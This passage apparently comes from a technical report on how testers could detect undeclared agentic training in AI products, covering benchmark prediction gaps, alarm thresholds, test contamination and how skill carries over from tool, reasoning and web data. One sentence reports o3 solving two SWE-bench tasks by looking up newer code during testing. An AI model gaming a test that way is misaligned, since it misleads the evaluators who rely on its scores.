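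A company or a government could produce better calibration data by training several models from the same base, with and without agent data, and publishing their scores on both ordinary and agentic tests. Singhal and colleagues' before-and-after comparison comes close, but all their versions had agentic fine-tuning. Until someone trains versions without it, a predictor fitted to agents can only estimate what agentic training would normally produce, and estimates for models without that training have to come from older, weaker models.

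## Deciding whether a product exceeds the prediction

The capability gap is a product's measured score minus its predicted score. Deciding how large the gap must be to suggest hidden agentic training is harder than calculating it. Every prediction has some error, so the tester has to know how large that error usually is for products without hidden training.

The measured score is uncertain because the tester used a limited number of tasks, and the predicted score is uncertain because models with the same general ability differ as agents. If these errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is

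SE = √(SE_measured² + SE_predicted²)

A common convention is to flag a product when its score exceeds the prediction by more than two standard errors. If the errors are normally distributed, this rule will still flag about 2% of products with no hidden agentic training. A tester who tries ten benchmarks and reports the largest gap will wrongly flag more of them, so it is better to choose the benchmark and the threshold before testing.

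An alarm is only a reason to look for causes. The tester checks for ordinary ones, such as test questions in the training data, and counts the gap as unexplained if it still exceeds the threshold afterward. Even an unexplained gap might reflect skill that carried over from declared training or was distilled from another company's agent.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that models' scores on an agent benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 points and a correlation of 0.90 with the predictor. The typical prediction error, or residual deviation, is then

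20 × √(1 − 0.90²) = 8.7 points

and an alarm needs a gap of about 17 points. If the correlation is only 0.46, the residual deviation is 17.8 points and an alarm needs about 36. Both correlations come from Epoch AI, which found a median of 0.90 and a minimum of 0.46 between its general index and the individual benchmarks. They are rank correlations, and each benchmark also contributes to the index, so 0.90 is probably optimistic for a new product.

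Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, measured these errors. Zhu took the scores of 96 model configurations on the same twelve benchmarks, four of which imitate paid work or require many steps with tools, and predicted each of those four from the other eleven for models left out of the fit. The typical error was 0.47 standard deviations with a simple average of the other scores and 0.43 with three underlying factors. If the standard deviation is 20 points, those errors are 9.5 and 8.7 points, close to the optimistic case above. But the eleven predictors included the other work benchmarks, which a tester looking for hidden training should leave out. With only release date and model scale as predictors, the error was 0.74 standard deviations, and a product would have to exceed its prediction by about 30 points to raise an alarm.

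Predictions can also be far off. On GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, a version of Grok 4.3 without reasoning scored 1.14 standard deviations above its prediction, more than three times the typical error for that benchmark. Zhu suggests that GDPval rewards agentic behaviour that the other benchmarks measure only indirectly.

The result also depends on the number of tasks. If the question-answering product scores 62% and the prediction is 40%, the gap is 22 points. With 500 tasks, the measurement error is 2.2 points and the combined standard error is 9.0, so the gap exceeds the threshold of 18. With 50 tasks, the measurement error is 6.9 points and the threshold rises to just over 22, so the same gap does not exceed it. Testing the product on more than a few hundred tasks helps little, because nearly all the remaining error is in the prediction.

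A predictor fitted to few models has an additional error. For a straight-line fit with residual deviation s,

SE_predicted = s √(1 + 1/n + z²/(n − 1))

where n is the number of models in the fit and z is how many standard deviations the product is from their average on the predictor. With 14 models, as Song and colleagues had, and a product two deviations above average, 8.7 points becomes 10.2. This still assumes that the line continues beyond the models that determined it.

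The correlation and the standard deviation must also come from the same group of models. A correlation of 0.90 across many years of models can fall to 0.38 among models released around the same time, whose agent scores are also closer together. In this example, the narrower group's standard deviation would be 9.4 points, so the residual deviation would still be 8.7 points. A tester who combined the narrower group's correlation with the broader group's standard deviation of 20 points would set the threshold at 37 points and miss most hidden training.

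### Would the alarm catch real agentic training?

The thresholds are large compared with many gains from known training. The table shows how often a two-deviation alarm would detect each of several such gains on SWE-bench Verified, ignoring measurement error. It assumes that the product would match its prediction on average without the training, and that the training didn't affect the predictor.

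| Training added | Gain (points) | Chance of alarm, correlation 0.90 | Chance of alarm, correlation 0.46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All post-training of MiMo-V2.5 | 36.3 | 98% | 52% |
| Update from DeepSeek-V3-0324 to V3.1 | 20.6 | 64% | 20% |
| First trajectory stage of Qin and colleagues' model | 17.2 | 49% | 15% |
| All post-training of Qwen3.5-35B | 15.2 | 40% | 13% |
| Trajectories in Nemotron's midtraining | 3.0 | 5% | 3% |

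Even with the better predictor, the alarm would miss about half of all gains the size of the one Qin and colleagues got from their first trajectories. The lack of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that a company trained no agents, and it is weaker still if the models used to build the predictor had agentic training themselves.

### The mark of a developer's priorities

If the gaps between predicted and measured scores were noise, a model's gap on one agent benchmark would not help predict its gap on another. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for patterns in the variation that general ability does not explain. It applied principal component analysis to scores on benchmarks created since 2023, using models with at least eight scores and filling in missing scores from the five most similar models.

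The first component captured about half of the variation. Its largest weights were all positive and similar in size, so it behaves like a measure of general capability. The second component gave its largest positive weights to agent benchmarks, including The Agent Company (simulated office work) and OSWorld (using a computer), and negative weights to tests of video, vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on it were all Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, which explains the word "Claudiness". Anthropic was known for concentrating on agentic coding, so the pattern suggests that a developer's emphasis on agents can be detected in its models' benchmark scores.

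The evidence for more than one component is weak. Epoch compared the components with those found in random data of the same shape, and the second was only borderline significant. Zhu ran a similar test on the newer data, and only one factor passed, although three factors predicted held-out scores slightly better than a single index did. Filling in missing scores from similar models may also have made the Claude models look more alike than they are.

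The second component would be a poor test of a single product. A model can score highly on it by being bad at video and mathematics, without being an unusually good agent. GPT-5 had one of the five lowest scores, yet its time horizon was more than three times that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had one of the five highest. The component measures a model's balance of skills, so a company that trained hard on everything would look unremarkable. It also cannot show what caused the balance, because the analysis contained no information about training.

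Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* offers a simpler comparison. It keeps each benchmark's estimated difficulty fixed and recalculates a model's capability from the benchmarks in one field. A model that scores 160 for software engineering and 155 overall is better at software than its overall score suggests. A field score can be based on as few as two benchmarks, so a tester should check the published 90% interval before treating a five-point difference as a real gap. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Claude's advantage in software engineering had persisted across most generations, while its weakness in mathematics may be shrinking.

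Epoch offers two explanations for why general capability accounts for so much. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, and developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" one, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers pay to train all of them. Benchmark data look much the same under both explanations. Epoch considers the second component slight evidence for the contingent explanation, and developers' heavy spending on specialised training environments stronger evidence, though that spending could also produce skills that generalise well.

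What a gap means depends on which reading is right. If the deep reading is right, a strong model will be a good agent even without agentic training, and such training will also raise its other scores, so there will be little gap to find. If the contingent reading is right, the product of a tool company that trained no agents should fall well below the usual prediction, so even matching it would be suspicious. DeepSeek-V3's mixed record as an agent suggests that each reading is partly right.

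### DeepSeek before and after

DeepSeek's V3.1, released in August 2025, is a useful test of how visible agentic training can be. DeepSeek (2025) called the model its first step toward "the agent era" and said post-training had improved tool use and performance on multi-step agent tasks. Because V3.1 can answer with or without long reasoning, DeepSeek compared it with two predecessors, the reasoning model R1-0528 and the chat model V3-0324.

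| Test (%) | V3-0324 | V3.1 without reasoning | R1-0528 | V3.1 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 81.2 | 83.7 | 85.0 | 84.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 68.4 | 74.9 | 81.0 | 80.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 43.0 | 56.4 | 73.3 | 74.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified, as an agent | 45.4 | 66.0 | 44.6 | – |
| Terminal-bench (terminal tasks) | 13.3 | 31.3 | 5.7 | – |
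| BrowseComp (hard web searches) | – | – | 8.9 | 30.0 |

From R1-0528 to V3.1, scores rose by 21 points on SWE-bench Verified and 26 on Terminal-bench, while knowledge and science scores hardly moved. The Decoder reports that R1 scored 59 and V3.1 scored 60 on an independent index of general ability. A predictor based on general ability would have predicted almost no change in agent scores.

Several differences complicate this comparison. DeepSeek ran V3.1's coding-agent tests without reasoning, which makes V3-0324 the closer baseline. The gain on SWE-bench Verified is about the same against that baseline, but the LiveCodeBench score also rose by 13 points, so better programming probably accounts for some of the gain. The BrowseComp figures come from different set-ups, because R1-0528 followed a predefined workflow. DeepSeek also trained V3.1's base model on another 840 billion tokens so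 that it could handle longer text, which helps with long agent logs. DeepSeek didn't publish how much of the post-training involved trajectories or rewards for completing tasks.

So the jump is consistent with the training DeepSeek announced, but its effect can't be isolated from these figures. An announced effort can also produce a much smaller gain. DeepSeek said one aim of its next update, V3.1-Terminus, was to improve coding and search agents, but the update raised the score on SWE-bench Verified by only 2.4 points.

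Comparing a product with its predecessor is often more sensitive than comparing it with the whole market, because successive models from one company tend to deviate from their predicted results in the same direction. If their residuals have a correlation of ρ, the standard error of the change in the gap is s√(2(1 − ρ)). With s at 8.7 points and ρ assumed to be 0.8, the standard error is 5.5 points, and the alarm threshold falls from 17 points to 11. This method detects only agentic training added between the two versions, because the effect of training both as agents largely cancels out.

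### Test questions in the training data

SWE-bench tasks come from public repositories, and a model trained on the original fix needs less skill to reproduce it. This contamination can make a product exceed the prediction without any agentic training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that was not specified in the task description, and the model's reasoning included roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

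OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each task for up to 15 turns, while another model judged how much the three revealed. Each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated the effect on scores by disguising the repositories. They reworded the bug reports, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote parts of it without changing what it did. Success on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points across four models, and renaming had the largest effect of any single change. On tasks created after the models' release, the disguise didn't reduce success, although the models needed more steps. The drop on the older tasks therefore seems to come mostly from lost familiarity.

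Contamination creates a gap only if it affects some models more than others, because equal contamination raises the prediction as much as the measurement. In this experiment, the difference between models was as large as 8.4 points. A tester should therefore run both the product and the reference models on disguised tasks. Suppose the question-answering product falls from 62% to 48% and its prediction, recalculated from the reference models, falls from 40% to 32%. The gap shrinks from 22 points to 16, below the threshold of 18.

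*BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) offers a method that works on closed products because it needs only the model's text output. It checks whether the model can complete rare snippets of a repository more often than chance, and then whether the fix was still in the public code at the model's training cutoff. On models with known training data, it ranked a contaminated task above a clean one about 90% of the time. Removing the flagged tasks cut the success rates of the top ten leaderboard entries by more than a fifth on tasks of medium difficulty. The effect shrank from 40% for 2023 entries to 5% for 2025 entries, so newer models seem to depend less on memory. The remaining tasks could also be harder for unrelated reasons.

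Comparing a product's patches with the official fixes is a weaker check. *SWE Atlas* (2026) found little resemblance between the two on its own tasks, but says this doesn't rule out memorisation. Wu and colleagues point out that a model can memorise the idea of a fix and write it differently, or arrive at the official fix by reasoning.

Private tasks avoid most of these problems. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on both public and private tasks. On the public benchmark SWE-bench Verified, CAISI (2026) measured 74% for V4 Pro and 79% for Claude Opus 4.6. On PortBench, a private benchmark that involves rewriting programs in another language, the scores were 44% and 60%. The two benchmarks test different skills, so contamination need not explain all of the wider gap on PortBench, but a tester who had seen only the public scores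 would have thought the models nearly equal.

A product may also look up the answer during the test. In an earlier review of its own records, CAISI found that o3 had solved two of 498 SWE-bench tasks by looking up newer versions of the code. That would change a score by less than half a percentage point. The remedy is to block internet access and read the records of successful runs.

### Computing power, coding data and scaffolds

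A company may have used more computing power for ordinary pretraining than it declared. The extra pretraining should raise most scores, so the tester can predict the agent score twice, once from the declared computing power and once from the product's results on non-agentic tests. If only the first prediction is too low, the model is stronger than the declaration implies, and the company probably understated its computing power. If both are too low, the excess performance is specific to agent tasks.

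Better coding data, such as whole repositories and histories of changes, can improve a software agent without any training on agent trajectories. Adding repository-level coding tests to the predictor accounts for some of this effect. The tester can also use agent tasks that need little code, such as web research or a household game. Good coding data would produce an advantage only on software tasks, so an advantage that also appears on the other tasks is harder to explain by coding data.

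A newer scaffold creates a false gap when the tester runs the product in one set-up and takes the reference scores from another. CAISI notes that its results on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, scaffolds and token budgets. The tester can check for this by running several reference models in the same loop as the product, with the same limits, and fitting the prediction to those results. If the product has a built-in scaffold that the tester can't remove, the tester can attribute the gap only to the whole system, not to the model's training.

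## Skill that carries over from tool and reasoning training

The question-answering company's model could exceed its predicted score even if the company trained it only on conversation, written problems and web search, as it declared. That training could still have made the model a capable agent, because a model that learns to check its reasoning, or to search again after a poor result, may also check its work and retry when it uses files and commands.

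Whether this happens depends on how well a skill transfers to tasks unlike the ones the model learned it on. Since 2025, several groups have trained models on one kind of task and tested them on another, and their results give a rough idea of how much transfer to expect.

### From one call to a long task

The simplest tool training teaches a model to write a single request in the right format. *rStar2-Agent* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a 14-billion-parameter mathematics model from Microsoft whose training began with 165,000 examples of function calls, along with ordinary instructions and chat.

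The model then trained on 42,000 mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. It could write a program, read the output or error message, reason about it and write another, for up to 10 turns at first and 15 later. Only a correct final answer earned a reward.

Multi-step search requires more decisions about where to go next. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes how the Russian company Yandex makes practice questions for this kind of search. Software starts from a web page, finds a person or thing mentioned there, moves to another page about it, and repeats this for up to ten links. It then writes one question that a model can answer only by tracing the chain backwards. Two strong models averaged 9.5 and 12 steps on these questions.

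The most involved tasks require the model to change its environment. Yandex also built artificial databases in which a model has to find, create, update and delete records while keeping the data consistent. Attempts averaged about 13 steps on the easy tasks and 27 on the hard ones. Repairing software can take even longer.

Developers use the word "agent" for very different parts of this scale. Shang and colleagues call their mathematics training "agentic reinforcement learning". *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) counts 5,908 problems solved with a code interpreter among its agent tasks, along with 50,275 search tasks, 24,667 software tasks and 4,417 general tasks. Another company could honestly describe the interpreter problems as tool training.

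### Where a rule could draw the line

A rule that permitted tools but restricted agents would have to draw a line somewhere on this scale. The line could depend on the length of training attempts, what earns a reward, or the training data.

Short attempts can train agents, which weakens the rule that is easiest to write down, a limit on length. Such a rule might allow at most ten turns per attempt, which an auditor could check in the training settings. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models by reinforcement learning in five environments, with limits of between 5 and 30 turns. In WebShop, a simulated online shop with a limit of ten turns, the 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 28.6 to 86.5. Training on only the easier WebShop tasks raised its score on the harder ones from 17.4 to 77.5. A limit low enough to prevent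 such training would also rule out much ordinary practice with a code interpreter.

A rule based on rewards would allow rewarding correct answers but forbid rewarding effects, such as a completed booking. The argument for this rule is that rewarding effects teaches a model to pursue them, which worries Bengio and others who want non-agentic systems. However, a model can learn agency without any reward, by imitating trajectories. The same reward can also be used in both agentic and non-agentic training. For example, a developer can reward a software patch for passing its tests whether the model explored the repository for fifty turns or wrote the patch in a single answer.

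A rule based on training data would forbid training on records of actions and the environment's responses. It would cover both imitation learning and reinforcement learning, because a model produces such records as it practises. Companies often store their training data, so inspectors could search it. However, these records are hard to define. A mathematics solution that contains a program and its output is already a short record of this kind. Yandex also converts ordinary text about multi-step procedures into tool-use trajectories, so a document that involved no agent can become agent data.

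The data line seems the best of the three if it comes with a list of exceptions, such as calculators, search engines and code interpreters, each with its own turn limit. An inspector with access to company records could check such a rule. This would be much harder for an outside tester, because a product's behaviour doesn't reveal whether the model was trained on runs of 15 turns or 50. The tester can only judge whether the permitted training would plausibly have produced the skill.

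### Mathematics with a code tool

Skill with a tool carries over well from one subject to another. In *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models to use a Python interpreter on mathematics problems only, with up to ten turns per problem. They then tested the models on three question sets that included physics, biology and business.

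The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 44.7% without any tool, 38.7% with the interpreter but no training, and 53.2% after training. The 32-billion-parameter model followed the same pattern, with 51.8%, 46.6% and 62.0%. Some of the gain must come from better reasoning rather than better tool use, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. Only the subject changed between training and testing. The interpreter and format stayed the same, and each question still had one answer.

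*rStar2-Agent* also reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics alone raised the model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, from 42.1% to 60.9%. It didn't improve tool use, as Shang and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion. On BFCL v3, a test of function calling, the model scored 63.1% before reinforcement learning and 60.8% after it. The paper's summary says that the model generalises to agentic tool use, and the final score did beat DeepSeek-V3's 57.6%, but the model had learned function calling from examples before reinforcement learning began.

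The model had nevertheless learned a good deal about using its own tool. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, between 10% and 15% of the tool calls in successful attempts still contained errors, because training didn't penalise a failed call if the final answer was right. Shang and colleagues therefore generated 32 attempts per problem and trained on 16, favouring correct attempts with few tool errors, and the error rate kept falling. In one published attempt, a mathematics library returned an error, and the model wrote a simpler version of the check, ran it and finished the problem. So a model can learn to recover from an error message by practising mathematics, but that practice didn't raise this model's score with unfamiliar tools.

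Another experiment found a partial gain on tasks closer to an agent's work. In *Mock Worlds, Real Skills*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and search problems with tools, and on invented tasks in which another language model simulated the user and the tools. The table shows the results on TAU-2, where the model serves a simulated customer, and on BFCL tasks that typically take 5 to 20 turns.

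| Training added to Qwen3-8B | TAU-2 airline (%) | TAU-2 telecom (%) | TAU-2 retail (%) | BFCL multi-turn (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 8.8 | 32.5 | 28.1 |
| Mathematics and search problems only | 22.0 | 26.1 | 38.2 | 37.9 |
| Invented tasks that spelled out the steps | 22.0 | 28.9 | 35.3 | 39.1 |
| Invented tasks that required questions to the user | 34.5 | 38.2 | 57.2 | 42.6 |

Training on mathematics and search alone produced about two-thirds of the full improvement on BFCL and two-fifths of it on TAU-2. This is the best evidence here for the innocent explanation, that agentic skill carries over from other training. The invented tasks added almost nothing when they spelled out the steps, but helped a lot when the model had to ask the user for missing details, as it does on TAU-2. Agentic training therefore also has to resemble the test in relevant ways to help much.

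Lyu and colleagues also compared their models with others trained on 30,000 mathematics and search examples, and concluded that the others showed no significant agentic improvement. Their figures, however, suggest some carry-over. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on these examples averaged about 36% on BFCL and 26% on TAU-2, compared with 28% and 19% for Qwen3-8B. The 14-billion-parameter model's BFCL average was about eight points higher with this training than without it, and its TAU-2 average was about the same.

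However, the starting models already had some agentic training. Lyu and colleagues note that Qwen3-32B had gone through reinforcement learning on synthetic tool-use tasks, and the smaller models in the same family may have been trained on similar material. So training on mathematics and search might have brought out an existing skill rather than created a new one.

### Repairing software without an agent loop

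Kimi-Dev, a 72-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is closer to the question-answering product because it repairs code. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025, *Kimi-Dev*) trained it mainly for a fixed workflow called Agentless. Software sets the order of the steps and prompts the model separately for each task, such as finding the file that contains the bug, writing a fix and writing a test that exposes the bug. The model completes each task without exploring the repository or choosing what to do next.

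Training began with a Qwen2.5 base model and about 150 billion tokens of midtraining data, largely from bug reports and code changes. The model then imitated DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning on the same kinds of question. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded the model for edits that passed the official tests, and for writing tests that failed before the fix and passed after it.

In the workflow, Kimi-Dev solved 48.0% of SWE-bench Verified with one patch and one test per task. With 40 patches and 40 tests per task, and software that ran the tests to choose a patch, it solved 60.4%. A customer who saw only the finished patch might assume an agent had done the work. The tester in the running example supplied the terminal and watched the model choose its own commands, so such a workflow can't explain what that product did.

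Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 5,016 trajectories from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and tested it as an ordinary agent, with up to 100 turns. It solved 48.6% of the tasks on a single try. To find out what the earlier training had contributed, they used the same trajectories to fine-tune the original base model and versions saved after midtraining and after the reasoning examples. The fully trained version needed only 100 trajectories to match the base model's best score with all 5,016.

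Kimi-Dev's earlier training therefore helped it learn to act as an agent much faster, but did not by itself make it an agent. Yang and colleagues also tested the four versions as agents without first training them on any agent trajectories, and the fully trained version did worse than the one trained only to imitate reasoning. They suggest that reinforcement learning had tied the fully trained version too closely to the format of the workflow.

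The fine-tuned agents also show which skills carried over. The next table gives the number of successes over three runs of the 500 tasks. The middle column shows how many attempts would have succeeded if the agent had submitted its first complete fix without testing it.

| Model that received the trajectories | First fix would have passed | Passed at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Original base model | 484 of 1,500 | 578 of 1,500 |
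| Fully trained Kimi-Dev | 605 of 1,500 | 718 of 1,500 |

Most of what carried over was skill at fixing bugs, since 121 of the 140 additional successes came from better first fixes. The later stages, in which an agent tests and revises its work, turned 13% of Kimi-Dev's remaining failures into successes, compared with 9% of the base model's. Kimi-Dev also kept solving more tasks when the turn limit rose above 70, while the fine-tuned base model levelled off at around 50. Kimi-Dev's earlier practice in reflection may have helped it use long attempts.

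Even this model had seen some agent data before the trajectories. Its midtraining mixture included about 20 billion tokens of synthetic data with "reasoning and agentic interaction patterns", which the model saw four times, so this data made up slightly more than half of the 150 billion tokens. An inspector could reasonably call this agentic training, even though the reinforcement learning that followed involved no agent loop.

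### When practice in two environments isn't enough

In contrast, *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports a case in which skill did not carry over. An experimental version of the model, whose agent training during reinforcement learning used only search and code environments, did no better on three benchmarks of general tool use than the checkpoint from before reinforcement learning. In one benchmark, the model deals with simulated customers. In the other two, it works through tool servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software.

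Reinforcement learning on synthetic agent tasks alone produced substantial gains on all three. To make these tasks, DeepSeek had an agent fill a database, write tools for reading it, and then write a task along with a program to check the answer. The agent then made each task gradually harder. One task asks for a three-day trip from Hangzhou that never repeats a city, hotel, restaurant or attraction, with spending limits that depend on the price of the second night's hotel. DeepSeek kept 4,417 tasks from 1,827 environments.

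DeepSeek's comparison doesn't directly test tool training, because the search and code training was itself agentic. If anything, that makes the result stronger evidence against the idea that agentic skill carries over from ordinary tool training. Agentic training in two environments didn't help in a third, so training on a few search engine calls seems even less likely to. The finished DeepSeek-V3.2 did well on toolsets that weren't used in its reinforcement learning, which suggests that the variety of environments mattered more than their resemblance to any one benchmark.

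### What Yandex's results can settle

Yandex reaches a similar conclusion about reasoning, with fewer published details. Its researchers took a checkpoint that had been through a reasoning stage with no tool-use data and fine-tuned it for agent work. The checkpoint did substantially worse on most agent benchmarks than a 35-billion-parameter Qwen base model that received the same fine-tuning. Adding synthetic tool-use data during pretraining closed much of the gap. In a later comparison, the version with agent data also trained more steadily under reinforcement learning and performed better at the end.

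Yandex gives no figures for these comparisons, and the Qwen model is an awkward baseline. If it was Qwen3.5-35B, which Yandex uses elsewhere in its report, it may have learned from agent data in pretraining. The gap would then show the value of agent data but give little evidence of how much reasoning contributed by itself.

The report's figures for the final training stage, which Yandex calls the reasoning stage, seem to favour carry-over. A checkpoint from before the stage scored 31.0% on SWE-bench Verified after agentic fine-tuning, and a checkpoint from after it scored 54.2% with the same fine-tuning. At first glance, reasoning training appears to have added 23 points of agentic skill.

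However, according to the report's summary, the stage was for "reasoning and agentic interaction". Yandex describes agent data that includes 7 billion tokens from the artificial databases, about 1 billion tokens of search trajectories, and software trajectories of unstated size. If the stage contained these, as the description implies, the 23 points are the joint effect of reasoning and agent data.

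The reasoning data may still account for much of the gain. Yandex reports that in a separate experiment, adding its software trajectories and examples made without an agent loop improved its software evaluation by only 3 points. That experiment may have started from a model already trained on other agent data, so subtracting 3 points from the 23-point gain wouldn't give the effect of the reasoning data. The stage also raised the share of competitive programming problems the model could solve within five attempts from 37.1% to 80.9%, and better programming should help with repairs. Longer context is an unlikely explanation, because the model had already trained on longer text before this stage.

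The other problem is that both checkpoints received agentic fine-tuning before the test, and a company that trained no agents would have skipped that step. Like the Kimi-Dev experiment, this one measures how well a model was prepared to learn from agent data. To measure carry-over, Yandex would need to run the final stage with reasoning data alone and test the result without agentic fine-tuning. The stage also helped less on the other benchmarks, with gains of 1.4 points on BFCL and 4.7 on TAU-2.

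### Distance between training and test

These results are easier to reconcile if skill weakens as the test tasks become less similar to the training tasks. Xi and colleagues provide the most systematic evidence, because they trained each model in one of five environments and tested it in all five. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Test | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
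| Easier WebShop tasks | Harder WebShop tasks | 17.4 to 77.5 |
| SearchQA (questions answered by searching) | WebShop | 28.6 to 47.1 |
| BabyAI (moving around a simple grid world) | WebShop | 28.6 to 10.3 |
| Any one environment | The other four, on average | 3.4 points higher |

Training raised scores by about 41 points on average in the training environment, twelve times the average gain in other environments. The 3-billion-parameter model also gained only 3.3 points in unfamiliar environments. Both models are small, so the proportions could be quite different for a leading product.

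The exceptions have understandable causes. WebShop and SearchQA both reward precise queries and careful reading of the results. Before training, the model tended to paste the whole instruction into WebShop's search box, but after training on SearchQA it searched for the important details. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and the model apparently came to rely on that list, which WebShop doesn't provide. Training in one setting can therefore make a model a worse agent in another.

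The other experiments mostly follow the same pattern. Chen and colleagues changed the subject but kept the tool, and found large gains. The mathematics model in *rStar2-Agent* was tested with new tools and formats and showed no improvement. Training DeepSeek's experimental version on code and search did not improve its performance with databases and simulated customers. Lyu and colleagues' partial gains on TAU-2 from training on mathematics and search are harder to explain, because TAU-2 looks distant from both. The low starting scores left room for general improvement, and Qwen3's earlier tool training may have made TAU-2 more similar to its training than it looks.

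A test task can differ from the training tasks in its length, its subject, its tools, the form of its feedback, whether actions have lasting effects, and whether the model must ask someone for information. Each of these can change separately, and length may matter least. No one has yet varied them one at a time in a large model, so a tester can rank a few tasks by their distance from training with some confidence but can't put numbers on those distances.

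Reasoning may also make up for some missing practice. DeepSeek-V3.2 has modes with and without long reasoning. Long reasoning raised its score on SWE-bench Verified only from 72.1% to 73.1%, but on MCP-Mark, whose tools it hadn't practised with, the score rose from 26.5% to 38.0%. The pattern isn't perfect, since its Terminal-Bench 2.0 score also rose by nine points. Both modes had agentic training, so the comparison doesn't measure carry-over. It does suggest that a model with strong reasoning might cope with unfamiliar tools better than the small-model experiments imply, although DeepSeek-R1's poor recovery as an agent shows that strong reasoning isn't always enough.

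### What carry-over explains in a product

If a company has declared that it trained a model with search or a code interpreter, that training already explains clean tool calls, sensible decisions about when to call the tool, and attempts that last ten or fifteen turns. If the training included running code, it also explains recovery from plain error messages. Declared training on written software problems would explain good first fixes, and Kimi-Dev shows how much of a repair agent's success can come from those fixes.

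Carry-over is a weaker explanation for recovery in a setting far from the declared training. Xi and colleagues describe a model trained in the household game ALFWorld, where it succeeded more than 90% of the time. Given search questions, it kept sending nearly the same query and getting the same results. A model trained on search questions also failed at first, but then made its queries more specific and found the answer. Recovery seems to depend partly on training in how to interpret failures in a particular environment, so a tester should plant the kinds of faults that the declared training wouldn't have covered. For the question-answering product, a file renamed halfway through the repair would be more informative than a search with no results.

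Success across many unrelated environments is also hard to explain by a narrow declared training programme. In DeepSeek's experiment, training in many invented environments produced this broad success, while training in only two did not. However, weak results outside software wouldn't rule out hidden agentic training in the question-answering product, because a company could train an agent for software alone and its product would remain ordinary elsewhere.

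A tester can check whether declared search training explains a product's skill by giving it tasks that are progressively less like search: web research, questions that need a little code, repository repairs, and tasks with invented tools and a simulated customer. Because the tasks differ in difficulty, the tester should compare each result with those of reference models of similar general ability. If the skill comes from search practice, the product's advantage over those models should be largest in web research and shrink as the tasks become less like it. An equally large advantage in repository repair suggests practice that the company didn't declare.

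Even then, the company may have an innocent explanation. Its "written problems" could have included thousands of real bugs, with the relevant files pasted into the question, as in Kimi-Dev's workflow. Repository repair would then be much closer to the declared training than it first appears, which would explain many of the good edits. It would be a weaker explanation for forty steps of choosing commands, undoing a bad edit and stopping at the right time, because the software makes those decisions in such a workflow.

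## Skill from web data, copied outputs and small fine-tunes

A company's model can learn agentic skills from web data, a stronger agent's outputs or a few dozen examples, even if the company never built an environment or rewarded the model for acting in one. If the company then says "we trained no agents", whether it is lying depends on what it knew and what counts as training.

### Agent records in ordinary data

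People have posted agents' logs online since AutoGPT became popular in 2023, and researchers now publish whole collections. *LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) takes three of these collections from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. The largest held 10,000 examples. Lyu and colleagues state that the pretraining or fine-tuning of modern models has already included many public agent datasets, but they don't measure how many.

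Nobody seems to have counted the agent logs in a large web collection. *Unlocking Implicit Experience* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the nearest measurement. It sampled about 250,000 passages from a filtered web collection and found that around 14% described an explicit procedure with several steps, such as how to claim back a hospital bill. These passages are not trajectories, because they rarely show someone acting, getting an unexpected reply and changing course.

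Xu and colleagues then used a strong model, GLM-4.6, to convert such passages into trajectories. For each passage, the model listed the steps and invented tools that could carry them out. It then wrote an entire conversation in one pass, including user requests, tool calls, tool replies and recoveries from errors. After training on 10,000 of these conversations, Qwen3-8B rose from 18.0% to 30.3% on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, and Qwen3-32B rose from 28.4% to 44.9%.

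The experiment ran no tools, so it shows that a developer can teach a good deal of tool use without an environment. It is weaker evidence that web text teaches agency by itself, because Xu and colleagues were in effect distilling GLM-4.6, which wrote every action. To show that the text itself teaches agency, someone would have to train a model on the same passages without converting them.

Agent logs that enter by accident would also make up a tiny share of the training data. If a web crawl picked up 10,000 logs of 40,000 tokens each, they would total 400 million tokens, or about 0.003% of a collection as large as DeepSeek-V3's. The 17-point gain that Qin and colleagues saw came from a training stage to which they had deliberately added trajectories. However, developers filter web data for quality and favour code late in pretraining, and either practice could unintentionally raise the share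 of agent logs.

Intent can't be inferred from the finished model, because a log changes the weights in the same way whether an engineer chose it or a quality filter happened to keep it. Some cases fall in between, such as when an engineer notices the logs and leaves them in because the scores went up. Evidence of intent would have to come from filter settings, data inventories and internal messages.

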